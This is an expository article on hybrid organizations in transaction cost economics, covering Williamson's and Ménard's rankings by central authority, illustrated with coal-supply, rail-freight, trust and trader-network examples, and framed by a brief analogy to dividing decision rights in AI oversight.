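# Hybrid organizations ranked by the strength of their central authority, and the ranking's use in designing AI oversight

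## What a hybrid organization is

A hybrid organization is an arrangement in which legally separate parties pool some decision rights and assets while each keeps control of its core assets. Examples include franchise chains, airline alliances, joint research ventures and farmers' cooperatives. Economists place hybrids between the market, where independent firms buy and sell, and the single firm, where managers give orders. Hybrids differ mainly in how much power the partners give to a central authority. Claude Ménard's *The Economics of Hybrid Organizations* (2004) ranks them by the strength of that authority, from networks held together by trust to networks with a formal governing body. Designers of oversight for artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar division of power, since they must settle which decisions an AI system makes by itself and which ones its supervisors keep.

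The ranking is based on transaction cost economics, a theory of why some economic activity takes place in markets and some inside firms. The American economist Oliver Williamson developed it from 1971 and shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for the work.

### Transactions and what they cost

A transaction, in this theory, is the transfer of a good or service from one stage of production to the next, where the two stages could belong to different owners. The Nobel Prize's *Economic governance*, a public summary of Williamson's work, gives the example of a coal mine that supplies a power plant. In some places one company owns both, and in others the plant buys coal from a separate company.

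In 1937, Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets work so well. He answered that trading has costs, and that a firm takes over an activity when it can handle it more cheaply than a market can. These transaction costs include the cost of drawing up and enforcing contracts. Ménard cites a broader definition that Ghosh and John suggested in 1999, which also counts the gains parties miss by never making a deal or by staying in one after a better option appears.

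Coase's idea had little effect for decades. Williamson (2009) recalled in *Transaction Cost Economics* that the concept got a bad name because economists could invoke some transaction cost to explain any outcome after the fact. He responded by naming the features of a transaction that make trading costly, so that economists could use the theory to make predictions.

One feature is that contracts are incomplete. If the mine and the plant sign a thirty-year contract, they can't list every event that might upset the deal, because people's foresight and ability to calculate are limited. Most of the gaps do no harm, but some do. For example, a new pollution rule might require the plant to burn coal with less sulphur. The mine can wash its coal, but the contract has no clause on who pays for the washing.

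A party may then behave opportunistically, which means breaking the spirit or letter of an agreement out of self-interest. The mine's owner might overstate the cost of washing, or insist on delivering exactly the coal the contract describes. Williamson thought that most people keep their promises most of the time, and that the danger lies in the exceptional cases where the stakes are high.

How much damage opportunism can do depends on asset specificity, the degree to which an investment loses value if its owner moves it to another use or partner. A plant beside a mine, with boilers designed for that mine's coal, is a highly specific asset. So is the knowledge that two staffs gain of each other's routines, or a brand name that several firms share. The plant's owner could choose among many suppliers before building, but afterwards the plant and the mine are mutually dependent, because each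 side's investment is worth much less without the other. Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation". For coal, distance is a rough measure of this dependence, since the two sides stand to lose more from a quarrel if the next mine and the next plant are farther away. The Nobel Prize summary cites a finding that a plant next to a mine is about six times more likely than other coal plants to be fully integrated with a mine.

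Tadelis and Williamson (2012), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, put the two conditions into a small model. Costly adjustment occurs only if a disturbance upsets the contract and no other supplier can replace the original one. They treat the contract's incompleteness as the probability of the first event and asset specificity as the probability of the second, and multiply them. If there is an even chance of a disturbance and the buyer could replace the supplier four times out of five, the chance of a costly adjustment is one in ten.

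Some of that cost is wasted. In an example from Tadelis and Williamson, two parties dispute a surplus of 10, which a court would split equally. If only one party hires a lawyer, that party gets three quarters. If a lawyer costs less than 2.5, each party does better by hiring one, whatever the other does. Both therefore hire lawyers, the split stays equal, and each ends up with 5 minus the fee instead of 5.

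### Buying on a market or producing inside a firm

If one company owns both the mine and the plant, its management can settle the dispute over washing by deciding whether to wash the coal and which division to charge for it. Economists call this power to decide by command "fiat". The divisions cannot sue each other over the decision because courts refuse to hear such disputes, a restraint Williamson calls "forbearance".

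Williamson argued that one giant firm does not own everything because integration improves coordination but weakens incentives. In principle, a firm could buy a mine, let the manager run it as before, and intervene only when joint action brings a gain. But this plan depends on promises that nobody can enforce. The new owner promises to let the mine keep its earnings, yet controls the accounts and can shift profit elsewhere. The owner must also promise to intervene only when it pays, and to report and share the gains honestly. The manager promises to look after machinery that now belongs to someone else, and neglect takes time to show. Because businesspeople foresee these problems, a purchase weakens the manager's incentive to cut costs.

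### From unstable middle forms to a class of their own

For years Williamson compared only these two poles, though he knew that arrangements existed between them. In 1972 the economist G. B. Richardson had pointed to a continuum of cooperation between firms. According to Ménard's short tribute to Williamson, *Mechanisms of Governance*, Williamson replied in his 1975 book *Markets and Hierarchies* that it was more useful to study the sharp differences between ordinary sales and hierarchy. He regarded the forms in between as ambiguous and, in the long run, unstable.

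Evidence from actual industries gradually weakened this view. Ménard (2021), in *Hybrids*, traces the steps. In 1979 Williamson accepted that parties facing large hazards might keep trading but add mechanisms to govern the relationship. By 1985 he was "persuaded that transactions in the middle range are much more common" than he had believed. Paul Rubin had applied the word "hybrid" to franchising in 1978, but the term had no theory behind it. Williamson (1991), in *Comparative Economic Organization*, supplied one. He treated market, hybrid and hierarchy (the firm) as three generic forms, each with its own way of coordinating and adapting, and compared them on four features.

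| Feature | Market | Hybrid | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | Courts enforce the terms as written | A flexible contract, with arbitration if talks fail | Courts leave internal disputes to management |
| Adaptation | Each party responds to prices on its own | Some separate and some joint adjustment | Management coordinates the response |
| Administrative control | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
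| Incentives | Strong, since each party keeps its own profit | Fairly strong | Weak |

The features come in bundles because some of them work badly together. Tadelis and Williamson say that combining strong incentives with strong central control is likely to cause conflict. For example, a mine that depends on its own profit will resist any order that reduces that profit.

Williamson worked out the contract law of hybrids most fully. A hybrid's contract provides for surprises. It sets a zone of tolerance within which each side absorbs small losses without complaint, requires a party that wants a change to disclose information supporting it, and sends the matter to an arbitrator if the parties cannot agree. Tadelis and Williamson cite a 32-year coal supply contract between the Nevada Power Company and the Northwest Trading Company as an example.

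Williamson described hybrids on the other three features with little more than the word "intermediate". Ménard objects that this places hybrids between the other two forms without explaining what a hybrid is.

### Separate and pooled assets

Ménard's definition starts from two firms. Firm 1's core business uses assets *A*, and firm 2's uses assets *B*. Each firm also has assets, *a* and *b* respectively, that would earn more if the firms used them jointly. In the coal case, *A* might be the mine with its machinery and *B* the generating station, while *a* and *b* might be the land and money that each company could put into a shared yard for washing and loading coal.

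Every asset carries a decision right, the power to decide how the asset is used. Someone other than the owner may hold this right. Ménard writes the decision rights as *DA*, *da*, *DB* and *db*. Every asset also has an expected payoff, written *ΠA*, *πa*, *ΠB* and *πb*. If the firms do not use *a* and *b* together, *πa* and *πb* are zero.

In a market, each firm keeps all its assets and rights and sells or leases their use, and no one has authority over both firms. In a merger, all four assets and all four decision rights pass to one organization, with a board of directors or similar body at the top. In a hybrid, the firms place the assets *a* and *b* and the decision rights *da* and *db* under joint arrangements and keep the rest. Firm 1 still decides about *A* and remains its residual claimant, the party that keeps what is left after all agreed payments. Firm 2 does the same with *B*. The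 two firms have to divide only what the pooled assets earn.

Ménard defines hybrids as arrangements in which two or more organizations pool important decision rights, and some property rights, while staying legally distinct and keeping control of their key assets. His definition is narrower than Williamson's. Two firms that trade closely for decades do not form a hybrid in Ménard's sense unless they also pool rights. The Nevada coal contract would qualify only if the companies shared rights over some asset, whereas Williamson's approach counts it as a hybrid because of its safeguards. Other scholars doubt that hybrids are a distinct class.

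The three forms adapt differently when circumstances change. In a market, the plant and the mine can each respond to the sulphur rule without the other's consent. The plant can buy cleaner coal elsewhere, and the mine can look for another customer. In a single firm, management orders the mine to wash its coal. In a hybrid, the partners have to agree on changes to what they have pooled. The plant's owner cannot order the shared yard to install new washing equipment, and the mine's owner cannot take the yard and use it for someone else. Unlike a division of a firm, each partner can leave, though it usually loses something by doing so.

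### Pooling, contracting and competing

The label covers so many arrangements that the economist Scott Masten suggested judging them case by case. In 2004, Ménard instead looked for what the published studies had in common. He found three regularities, each of which creates a problem for the partners. These regularities are one scholar's reading of a large and mixed body of research, mostly case studies and surveys. He drew almost entirely on agreements among several parties because he thought they show the traits of hybrids more clearly than agreements between two.

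All hybrids pool resources. For example, airlines in an alliance coordinate timetables, maintenance and frequent-flyer programmes, and producers who share a collective trademark invest in one reputation. Unlike firms trading in an anonymous market, partners in a hybrid need to choose each other carefully. They also have to plan together and share information that some may prefer to keep private. Pooling makes free riding possible, because a producer who sells poor goods under the common trademark saves money while the whole group loses reputation. The partners therefore need to cooperate, but they formed a hybrid instead of merging to keep the benefits of deciding separately.

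Contracts deal with part of this difficulty, but the contracts in hybrids are surprisingly plain. Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade found in 1997 that franchise contracts are largely uniform, although the standard economic theory of incentives predicts that a franchisor will adjust each outlet's agreement to its location and risks. When conditions change, franchisors alter how much they franchise more than they alter the terms. Robert Eccles studied 38 American house builders in 1981 and found that they chose over 80% of their subcontractors by negotiation instead of formal bidding. Something other than the contracts evidently kept these firms together, because each contract was short and covered a single project, while the working relationships usually lasted more than five years and one had lasted 37.

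Ménard concludes that contracts in hybrids provide only a framework. A contract that covered every contingency would be too expensive to write and too rigid to work under. Partners also want the gaps, because they chose a hybrid in order to adjust to events they could not foresee, and a complete contract, even if possible, would prevent that. In 1931, the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn had similarly described business contracts as a rough guide around which the real relationship varies, with the courts as a last resort.

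Partners in a hybrid also continue to compete with each other. Franchisees of one chain may pursue the same customers, and companies that share a research project may sell rival products. A mine and a plant hardly compete, but if three mines shared the washing yard, each would want its own coal to go first. Hybrids also compete with other hybrids, and a member may defect to a rival group where the specific investments are modest. Partners tend to underestimate at first how much they will depend on each other. They discover it when something has to change, which is also when they are most likely to quarrel.

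A hybrid therefore needs some way of making the decisions that its contract leaves open. Some rely on managers who know each other well, others on a joint committee or an arbitrator, and others on a separate entity with power over the pooled assets. Ménard's later work calls such an entity a "strategic centre". More generally, the central authority in an arrangement is the person, firm or body that can make decisions binding on the parties. Suppose that the three mines and the plant outgrow their yard, and that their contract sets quality standards and a formula for running costs but has no clause on expansion. A court has no term to enforce, and no common owner can give the order, so the partners need another way to decide whether to build.

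## How mutual dependence and uncertainty are supposed to decide the form

The owners of the washing yard could talk until they all agree, or they could give a manager or a board the power to decide. According to Ménard, their choice depends on how much their investments depend on each other and how uncertain their joint work is. He assumes that the partners have already rejected both an ordinary market and a merger, and applies the matching rule, the claim that parties choose the form whose governance costs are lowest for their dependence and uncertainty. Williamson had used the rule to explain the choice between market, hybrid and firm. Ménard uses it within the hybrid class to explain why some partners rely on trust while others submit to a formal governing body.

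### From joint investment to tighter control

Partners can become dependent on each other by investing separately in complementary assets, as when a mine buys machinery for the grade of coal that one plant burns. They can also pay together for a shared asset, such as the yard. Separate investments leave the choice of form fairly open, since a contract may be enough if the assets complement each other only slightly, but a shared investment creates strong dependence at once.

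Many of these assets are people and reputations. A franchisor worries more about choosing and supervising franchisees who could damage the brand than about buildings that would be hard to reuse. Partners also need managers who have spent the time and effort to learn how the two firms work together. Thomas Palay described such go-betweens in American rail freight in 1985.

Dependence makes opportunism more tempting, because the other partners cannot easily leave. Ménard borrows Ghosh and John's distinction between two kinds of misconduct. A partner may cut its own costs at the group's expense, for example by sending badly sorted coal to the yard. It may also impose costs on the others to force better terms, for example by holding back deliveries when the plant's stocks are low. No contract covers every such move, so the partners add rules and enforcement of their own. Ménard concludes that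 the more specific the mutual investments are, the greater the risk of opportunism and the tighter the control. More specific investments also increase disputes over who gets the gains, which likewise lead to tighter control.

### Where uncertainty comes from

Uncertainty comes second in the argument, because no hybrid would exist without some dependence between the partners. Once specific assets tie the partners together, uncertainty affects how much they pool and how closely they coordinate. Ménard distinguishes uncertainty about inputs, output, the work process and the surrounding institutions.

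Partners often cannot observe the quality of what the others contribute. Inputs from outside the group can be even harder to judge, because the supplier has made no commitment to the group. During the mad cow crisis, for example, cattle farmers could hardly trace the feed they had bought. Uncertainty about output arises when it is hard to tell whether goods meet the common standard, or when demand changes. Researchers have tried to measure it through the accuracy of sales forecasts and the stability of market shares.

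The work process creates a less obvious problem because partners pool only some of their resources, so the joint work overlaps with activities outside the agreement. If dirty coal leaves the yard, the washing equipment may have failed, or one of the mines may have loaded too much rock. The cause is hard to establish, so the partners may dispute who should bear the loss. Research projects are especially prone to such disputes because they involve complex technology and skills that outsiders cannot judge.

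Laws and courts are a further source of uncertainty. In Williamson's account, changes in the institutional environment alter the relative costs of market, hybrid and firm. Joanne Oxley tested this idea on technology transfers and found that how property rights were defined and enforced significantly influenced whether firms used a contract or shared ownership. When Ménard wrote in 2004, few other studies had examined how institutions affect the choice among hybrids.

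For Ménard, the choice of form depends less on the source of uncertainty than on whether the uncertainty is consequential, meaning too costly to settle in advance by contract clauses. Growers of labelled tomatoes and beans, for example, make specific investments for the label but also grow other crops. They can switch if the labelled crop disappoints, so they keep their arrangement close to an ordinary market. The same reasoning applies to individual clauses. Partners who face little uncertainty can tie the price to an index, while those who face a lot may authorize named managers to make adjustments.

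### When both conditions are present

Ménard argues that mutual dependence mainly explains the risk of opportunism, and uncertainty mainly explains the risk of coordination failures. If only one condition is present, the partners lean towards contracts. If both are present, he writes, the governance "becomes much more authoritarian".

The yard shows why the combination might matter. If the mines and the plant cannot do without the yard but coal quality and demand never vary, they can agree on a schedule and a cost formula once and follow them for years. If quality and demand vary a great deal but every partner could have its coal washed elsewhere or buy it already clean, the others have little power to exploit a partner, because it can leave. If the partners need the yard and conditions also keep changing, they have to keep making new decisions, using information from companies that may gain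 by distorting it. They then need flexibility, control and protection against cheating at the same time. Ménard considers the strength of these needs a very good predictor of how far partners centralize their decisions.

Ménard's own examples do not fully fit this summary. He reports that house building and the high-quality segment of the French poultry industry are tightly coordinated although their assets are standardized. If uncertainty alone leads to contracts, these industries should have looser arrangements. One could reply that the specific asset is human, because builders and subcontractors who have worked together for years know each other's habits, and Ménard lists subcontracting among the cases where such knowledge matters. But this reply makes the rule harder to test, because researchers who may look for hidden dependence whenever they find tight control can explain any outcome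 after the fact.

### The cost curves

In 1991 Williamson put the matching rule into a diagram. The horizontal axis shows asset specificity, *k*, and the vertical axis shows the cost of governance. Each form has a curve: *M*(*k*) for the market, *X*(*k*) for the hybrid and *H*(*k*) for the firm, or hierarchy. Two conditions give the diagram its shape:

- At zero specificity, the market is cheapest and the firm dearest: *M*(0) < *X*(0) < *H*(0).
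- As specificity rises, costs climb fastest in the market and slowest in the firm: *M*′ > *X*′ > *H*′ > 0.

The first condition holds because a firm pays for managers and administration, and weakens incentives, even when its divisions could easily trade with outsiders. The second holds because disputes between separate companies become more expensive as the companies depend more on each other, while a firm can settle disputes between its divisions by fiat. A form with a higher fixed cost therefore has a flatter slope. Parties choose the form with the lowest cost curve at their level of specificity, so they use the market up to some point *k*₁, a hybrid between *k*₁ and *k*₂, and a firm beyond *k*₂.

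Even when these two conditions hold, a hybrid may never be the best choice. Its cost curve must also pass below the point where the market's curve crosses the firm's. If hybrids cost slightly too much to run, parties would move straight from market to merger as their dependence grew.

A formal model by Ellingsen and Miettinen (2025) produces a similar order from explicit assumptions. In the model, parties can write full contracts about investments and about control of assets and labour, but they cannot fix final production decisions in advance, and later bargaining is inefficient. If sunk costs are low, the suppliers own the assets and sell on an ordinary market. If sunk costs are large, at most one supplier is active. The buyer then offers an independent supplier a "master supply agreement" if specificity is low, or owns the asset and employs the supplier if specificity is high. Specificity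 therefore affects the form only when sunk costs are large, a condition that Williamson's diagram does not show separately.

Ménard extended the diagram by dividing the hybrid range into several forms. *Hybrid Organizations* (Ménard, 2011) presents a later version with four forms, in rising order of control: networks that mainly share information, agreements based on close relationships, networks under a leader, and arrangements with a formal authority. The information-sharing networks replace the trust-based form in his 2004 ranking. When partners concentrate decision rights, property rights or control over the gains, he argues, they coordinate more easily but their governance costs rise. Partners who want the most value from their joint work at the least governance cost will therefore stay on whichever curve is lowest.

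### A worked example

Neither version of the diagram has numbers, so an invented example may help. Let the cost of governing a hybrid be

cost = *a* + *b* × *u* × *k*

where *k* is mutual dependence and *u* is consequential uncertainty. The fixed cost *a* covers meetings, staff and rules, which the partners pay for even if nothing goes wrong. The number *b* measures how badly the form copes when dependent partners meet surprises. The table gives each form's two numbers and its cost when dependence is 5.

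| Form | *a* | *b* | Cost at *u* = 1 | Cost at *u* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 2 | 1.0 | 7 | 12 |
| Relational network | 3 | 0.7 | 6.5 | 10 |
| Leading firm | 5 | 0.4 | 7 | 9 |
| Formal governing body | 8 | 0.2 | 9 | 10 |

Partners should switch from one form to the next at the point where the two cost the same. Trust and the relational network cost the same when 2 + *uk* = 3 + 0.7*uk*, which gives *uk* = 3.3. The relational network and the leading firm cost the same at *uk* = 6.7, and the leading firm and the formal body at *uk* = 15. If uncertainty is 1, the switches come at dependence levels of 3.3, 6.7 and 15. Doubling uncertainty to 2 halves those levels to 1.7, 3.3 and 7.5.

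Partners whose mutual dependence is 5 should choose a relational network when uncertainty is 1. If uncertainty rises to 2, they should accept a leading firm, even though they have not invested any more in each other.

The differences in cost are small, however. At the lower level of uncertainty, a relational network costs 6.5, while both trust and a leading firm cost 7. Partners could easily misjudge such a gap, or decide that reorganizing isn't worth the trouble. Small gaps may partly explain why different forms often exist side by side in one industry, a puzzle Ménard raises about his own typology. In French quality-label poultry, a loose network, a tightly coordinated cooperative system and a nearly integrated group competed for over twenty years.

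### Uncertainty as a hidden variable

The example's results rely on multiplying uncertainty by dependence, a formula Ménard does not give. He admits that his 2004 figure includes uncertainty only implicitly, in the effect of asset specificity, and says it is a distinct variable that deserves explicit treatment. His 2021 typology has no axis for uncertainty either. In it, he ranks arrangements by how far the partners centralize decisions and how tightly they control their pooled property, and he traces both to the specificity of what they pool. He treats uncertainty mainly as a reason for forming a hybrid at all.

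The omission matters because uncertainty could enter the costs in other ways. Suppose the formula were *a* + *bk* + *cu*, with the same *c* for every form. More uncertainty would then raise all four costs by the same amount, and the partners would have no reason to change form. The rule's prediction of a stronger centre holds only if surprises do more damage to loosely governed partners than to tightly governed ones. The multiplication builds this assumption into the example. Ménard supports it with case studies and with the argument that surprises make cheating hard to detect, but his figure does not show it.

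### Whether uncertainty strengthens the centre or ends the hybrid

Williamson's 1991 conclusion about uncertainty seems to conflict with Ménard's. He argued that frequent disturbances can make any form work less well but harm hybrids most. Partners in a hybrid need each other's consent, which takes time to obtain, so a new disturbance may arrive before they have dealt with the last one. Each renegotiation also gives them another chance to bargain for private advantage. As disturbances become more frequent, hybrids should therefore give way to markets where specificity is low and to firms where it is high. Under Ménard's rule, the same partners would stay together and strengthen their central authority.

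Foss (2007), in *"Disturbances" in Transaction Cost Economics*, called Williamson's discussion sketchy and questioned its focus on frequency. If partners can anticipate disturbances, he argued, their frequency should not matter. For instance, if the plant burns more coal every winter, the yard's owners can write a clause about winter deliveries. A single unexpected pollution rule could do more harm. Williamson may have had surprises in mind, since he described hybrid contracts as preparing for "unanticipated disturbances". If his variable is limited to surprises, it comes close to Ménard's consequential uncertainty, but Williamson and Ménard still disagree about its effect.

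Foss found almost no research on whether disturbances destabilize hybrids. He reported one study that came close, Yadong Luo's study of 188 foreign joint ventures in an emerging economy. Luo expected partners to behave more opportunistically when their industry's structure was unstable, when they could not verify information and when they could not rely on the law. He found the effect for the last two conditions. It was stronger in ventures that depended more on the host country and weaker in fast-growing industries. The result supports both economists' claim that uncertainty leads to opportunism. It does not show which economist is right about the form that follows, because Luo measured the partners' conduct and the ventures' performance but did not compare the forms that partners chose in response.

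Other evidence counts against the strong version of Williamson's claim. *Beyond generics*, a study of control within hybrids and firms, examines two kinds of hybrid that survive high specificity and high uncertainty, namely the supply networks of Japanese car makers and venture capital. In standard theory, hybrids are unworkable in such conditions because partners cannot specify in advance what each has to deliver. Japanese car makers often order a part before they can describe it in detail. They use a series of short contracts, keep at least two suppliers for important parts where they can, and favour those that have performed well. They also follow the supplier's work closely enough to correct it along the way. Venture capitalists similarly invest in stages, each just large enough to take the young company to its next milestone.

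These cases show that a hybrid can cope with uncertainty, but they only partly support the idea that it needs a stronger centre. The car maker acts as a leading firm and has great influence over its suppliers. According to *Beyond generics*, though, the arrangement works through both market incentives and intensive exchange of information. A supplier works hard because a rival could win the next order, and the buyer can judge that effort because it sees how the supplier works. A hybrid whose partners had no rivals to compare them with, or would not let the buyer see how they worked, might gain much less from the same central authority.

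Williamson's argument also depends on how much consent a hybrid requires. Adding a merged firm to the worked example, with invented values of *a* = 12 and *b* = 0.1, shows this. With dependence held at 5, the partners should use a leading firm until uncertainty reaches 3 and a formal body until it reaches 8, and merge only after that. If waiting for consent adds 2*u* to the cost of every hybrid and nothing to the cost of the merged firm, the partners should merge as soon as uncertainty passes 2, and a formal body is never the cheapest choice, which is what Williamson predicts for partners who depend heavily on each other.

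But a central authority that can bind the partners does not need their consent for every change. Suppose that this power cuts the cost of waiting to *u* under a leading firm and to 0.5*u* under a formal body, but leaves it at 2*u* under the two looser forms. The leading firm is then the best choice until uncertainty reaches 2, and the formal body is best from 2 to 4. A hybrid therefore remains the best choice up to a level of uncertainty twice as high as when every change needed everyone's consent, but half as high as when consent cost nothing. On these assumptions both economists are partly right, because rising uncertainty first favours a stronger centre and later favours abandoning the hybrid.

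How long a real hybrid lasts would then depend on which assets the disturbances affect. If the yard's owners set up a board that decides by majority, the board can respond to the sulphur rule by ordering new washing equipment even if one mine objects, but it cannot order that mine to dig a cleaner seam, because the mine is not among the pooled assets. If most disturbances affect the mines themselves, the partners must again ask for each other's consent, however strong their board is.

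## Coordination by trust, by a relational network and by a leading firm

Many partners never create a board like the one at the washing yard. In his 2004 ranking, Ménard places three forms below the formal governing body. Partners who rely on trust each keep control of their own decisions and adjust to one another. Members of a relational network follow rules and conventions that the whole group shares. In a network with a leading firm, one member directs the others. Central authority increases from each form to the next, but real arrangements often mix features of two forms.

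### Trust

When partners rely on trust, each decides for itself and nobody can bind the others. If the power plant needs cleaner coal next month, its fuel buyer might ask the mine's sales manager for help, and the manager might agree because the mine will need a favour later. Ménard describes this as loose coordination through mutual influence and reciprocity. He still regards it as a weak form of government because particular people have the job of keeping it going.

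His example comes from American rail freight, which Thomas Palay studied in the early 1980s. A law of 1887 required railroads to carry goods at published rates open to every customer. *The Evolution of Contracting* (Macher, Mayo and Sappington, 2023) describes how strictly the regulator applied it. In 1961 the New York Central Railroad agreed to give a carpet shipper a lower rate in return for a promise of at least 80% of the shipper's yearly traffic between Chicago and Amsterdam, New York. The regulator declared the contract illegal, and a federal court upheld the ruling.

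Railroads and car makers still needed special arrangements. A multi-level flatcar, for instance, has almost no use except carrying automobiles, so whoever pays for it depends on the other side's continued business. The published rates committed a railroad only to its "best efforts" and did not protect such an investment. The two sides therefore made informal promises and relied on experienced managers to make sure both kept them. Palay described these managers as having "long memories, sound hearts, and a penchant for looking both ways".

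Ménard suggests that partners who use such managers save on lawyers and avoid confrontation. The managers also settle disputes, including those over how to divide the gains. If they fail, no higher authority can decide the matter. The injured side can only stop doing favours, or take its business elsewhere when the current agreement ends.

A small calculation shows when the prospect of losing that business is enough to keep a partner honest. Suppose that honest dealing with the plant earns the mine *v* a year, and that the relationship has a chance *p* of surviving each further year. The mine's expected future earnings are then

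*v* × *p* / (1 − *p*).

If *v* is 2 and *p* is 0.8, the relationship is worth 8 to the mine. A mine that seeks only profit will pass up a gain of 7 from cheating the plant, but not a gain of 10. This kind of trust can therefore fail when cheating once would bring an unusually large gain, or when one side expects the relationship to end soon, perhaps because the seam is running out.

It can also fail for reasons outside the formula. When the two managers retire, their successors may not know which favours are outstanding. Larger groups are also more difficult because every pair of partners needs people who know each other, and the number of pairs rises from six with four partners to 190 with twenty.

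Palay's evidence fits the ranking only in part. In *The Governance of Rail-Freight Contracts*, Palay (1981) sorted transactions by whether they required specialized investment and examined how the parties governed them. Shippers and railroads with specialized investments relied on trust and shared interests, while those with standard investments stayed closer to ordinary market dealing. This supports the claim that dependent partners need more than a market. But trust is the lightest form in Ménard's ranking, so it should suit partners who depend little on each other. A car maker and a railroad with purpose-built flatcars depend on each other a great deal.

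The law probably explains the mismatch, because partners who may not sign a contract cannot choose freely among the forms. Contracts spread widely after Congress made them broadly legal for rail in 1980. Macher and his co-authors analysed about 15 million sampled shipments from 1987 to 2014 and found that contracts came to cover nearly all coal and container traffic, but only about a quarter of farm products, whose origins and destinations are harder to predict. Asset specificity was among the factors that significantly affected the choice. Palay's case shows how trust can work between highly dependent partners, but it is weak evidence that they would choose trust if they could legally sign a contract. The spread of contracts also doesn't prove that the managers had failed, because contracts leave gaps and the same people may have continued to fill them.

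### Whether commercial trust is only calculation

The mine in the calculation stays honest because honesty is profitable. Williamson (1993), in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*, argued against calling this "trust", writing that the word is "redundant at best and can be misleading" when people apply it to business.

His best-known example is a telephone call. A Norwegian shipowner had repairs done in an Amsterdam shipyard and needed money to pay for them. A manager at Hambros, a London merchant bank, lent him £200,000 without a contract or any other paper. The sociologist James Coleman had presented the loan as a clear case of trust, but he had also explained it as a bet. A rational lender should make the loan if

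*p* / (1 − *p*) > *L* / *G*,

where *p* is the chance of repayment, *L* the possible loss and *G* the possible gain. Suppose that the bank stood to gain £20,000. It should then lend only if the odds of repayment were better than ten to one, a probability of about 91%. If the loan would also bring in future business worth £30,000, odds of four to one, or 80%, would do.

Williamson accepted this kind of explanation and concluded that trust added nothing to it. In his account, the bank lent the money because it knew the shipowner better than other lenders did and had the best prospect of further business with him. He kept the word "trust" for relations between family, friends and lovers. People who trust each other in this sense do not monitor one another, are inclined to forgive, and treat the relationship as a whole instead of weighing each exchange. He thought this attitude had no place in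 commerce, where a sensible party has to watch the risks.

Critics attacked Williamson's argument from opposite directions. Craswell (1993), in *On the Uses of "Trust"*, doubted the exception for friends and family. If people in close relationships always act as a calculating person would, an outside analyst can explain their conduct by calculation, whatever they believe about their own motives. The sociologist Lucien Karpik objected to applying calculation so widely in business. Two parties can cooperate by calculation only if they observe the same facts and measure them on the same scale. He argued that Williamson confuses calculation with judgement. A banker who forms an opinion of a shipowner's character is judging, even if an economist can later write the decision as a formula.

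Williamson's definition of calculation strengthens Karpik's point. It requires the parties to know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, yet Williamson's own theory of contracts starts from the premise that people cannot foresee everything that matters. Guido Möllering reviewed two decades of the debate in 2014, including 432 articles that cited Williamson's, and named this kind of uncertainty, where nobody can give reliable odds, as one of the central issues. People may make do with rough odds on a loan to a known shipowner, as a defender of Williamson could answer, but that is harder to believe of a research project whose results nobody can describe beforehand.

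Cohen (2014), in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, accepts much of Williamson's case but still finds room for trust in business. Cohen defines trust as relying on another party's commitment to do something, and the reasons for relying on it may be thoroughly calculated. A firm might decide that relying on a supplier's word is cheaper than writing a contract, and from then on really rely on it. If the firm relied only on the supplier's hope of future profit, it would be making a bet, not trusting the supplier. An observer could not tell the two cases apart, since the firm deals without a contract in both.

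This dispute is partly about the word "trust", and Ménard's form with the weakest central authority exists under either name. He explains trust between firms mainly by their need to keep dealing with each other, which is a calculated reason. Much of what he calls trust would not meet Cohen's stricter standard, which excludes reliance on contracts, sanctions or monitoring.

But the two explanations predict different conduct when a relationship is about to end. A mine in its last year of production has no future sales to lose, so a purely calculating owner would ship dirty coal, while an owner who felt bound by a promise would not. The explanations also predict different effects from inspecting the coal. If the owner's honesty rests on calculation, testing every wagon should improve it by making cheating easier to catch. If the plant has been relying on the owner's word, testing replaces that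 reliance with a check, and the owner may or may not still feel bound by the promise.

### Relational networks

In a relational network, a group of firms or traders shares rules that go beyond what any two of them have agreed. Members still make their own business decisions, and no member commands the rest. Ménard compares such a network to a club. The group's history, a shared understanding of who is good at what, and social ties control the members. Newcomers usually join through past dealings or a good reputation.

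A shared convention can save members a lot of bargaining. Ménard cites a study of the fishing industry by Arruñada and colleagues, which found that the rules for dividing a catch's revenue among the boat's owner, the captain and the crew had changed little for centuries. Nobody has to negotiate the split before each voyage or argue afterwards about whose effort produced the catch.

William Ouchi's 1980 theory of clans explains why shared values can be useful. Ouchi wrote that clans develop where teamwork is common and technology changes often, so that "individual performance is highly ambiguous". Paying people by results works poorly if nobody can tell who produced the result, and giving orders works poorly if the supervisor cannot tell whether people carried them out properly. People who have absorbed the same goals need less of either. Ouchi's theory covers relations within companies as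 well as between them, so a clan is not always a hybrid. But the same mechanism applies when several laboratories work on one drug and no one can tell whose idea made it succeed.

Shared values do not stop everyone from cheating, so many networks also exclude people who cheat. The classic case is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century and employed one another as agents in distant ports. An agent handling goods far from their owner could easily have misreported the price. In a 1993 study based on the traders' surviving letters, Avner Greif argued that members hired their agents from within the group, and that if an agent cheated one member, all of them refused to employ him until he had repaid the loss.

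In the earlier example, a mine would cheat a power plant for 10 because their relationship was worth only 8 to it. If the mine sold to three plants on equal terms, and all three would drop it for cheating one, it would lose 24 by cheating, so a group of plants can deter cheating that a single plant could not.

The other two plants have no obvious reason to join the boycott, since the mine has done them no harm and refusing its coal may mean giving up a good bargain. Greif, writing about merchants' agents, answered that an outcast is a worse person to hire. An honest agent can expect work from many merchants and would lose all of it by cheating, while an outcast has only his current job to lose, so an employer has to pay him more to keep him honest. In the coal example, a mine that everyone else has dropped would need to earn 2.5 a year instead of 2 from its one remaining customer before honesty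 was worth 10 to it. Each member can do better by dealing with someone in good standing, so self-interest supports the boycott as long as everyone expects the others to keep to it.

In the same example, the mine would gain 30 and lose only 24 if it could cheat all three plants at once. Exclusion therefore works against members who cheat one partner at a time, but it may not stop a member who has decided to leave and takes as much as possible first. It also works only if the others hear about the cheating, and members who cannot judge whether an accusation is true may end up punishing honest people.

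Diamond dealers have tried to solve the second problem with arbitration. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) describes how they keep their disputes out of the public courts. Diamonds are small, valuable and easy to hide, and dealers often hand them over on credit, so a slow lawsuit is little help to a dealer who has not been paid. Members of the New York dealers' club agree to take these disputes to the club's own arbitrators. A member who ignores an award risks suspension or expulsion, and dealers in other cities may hear of it, so the member could lose a livelihood as well as the disputed sum.

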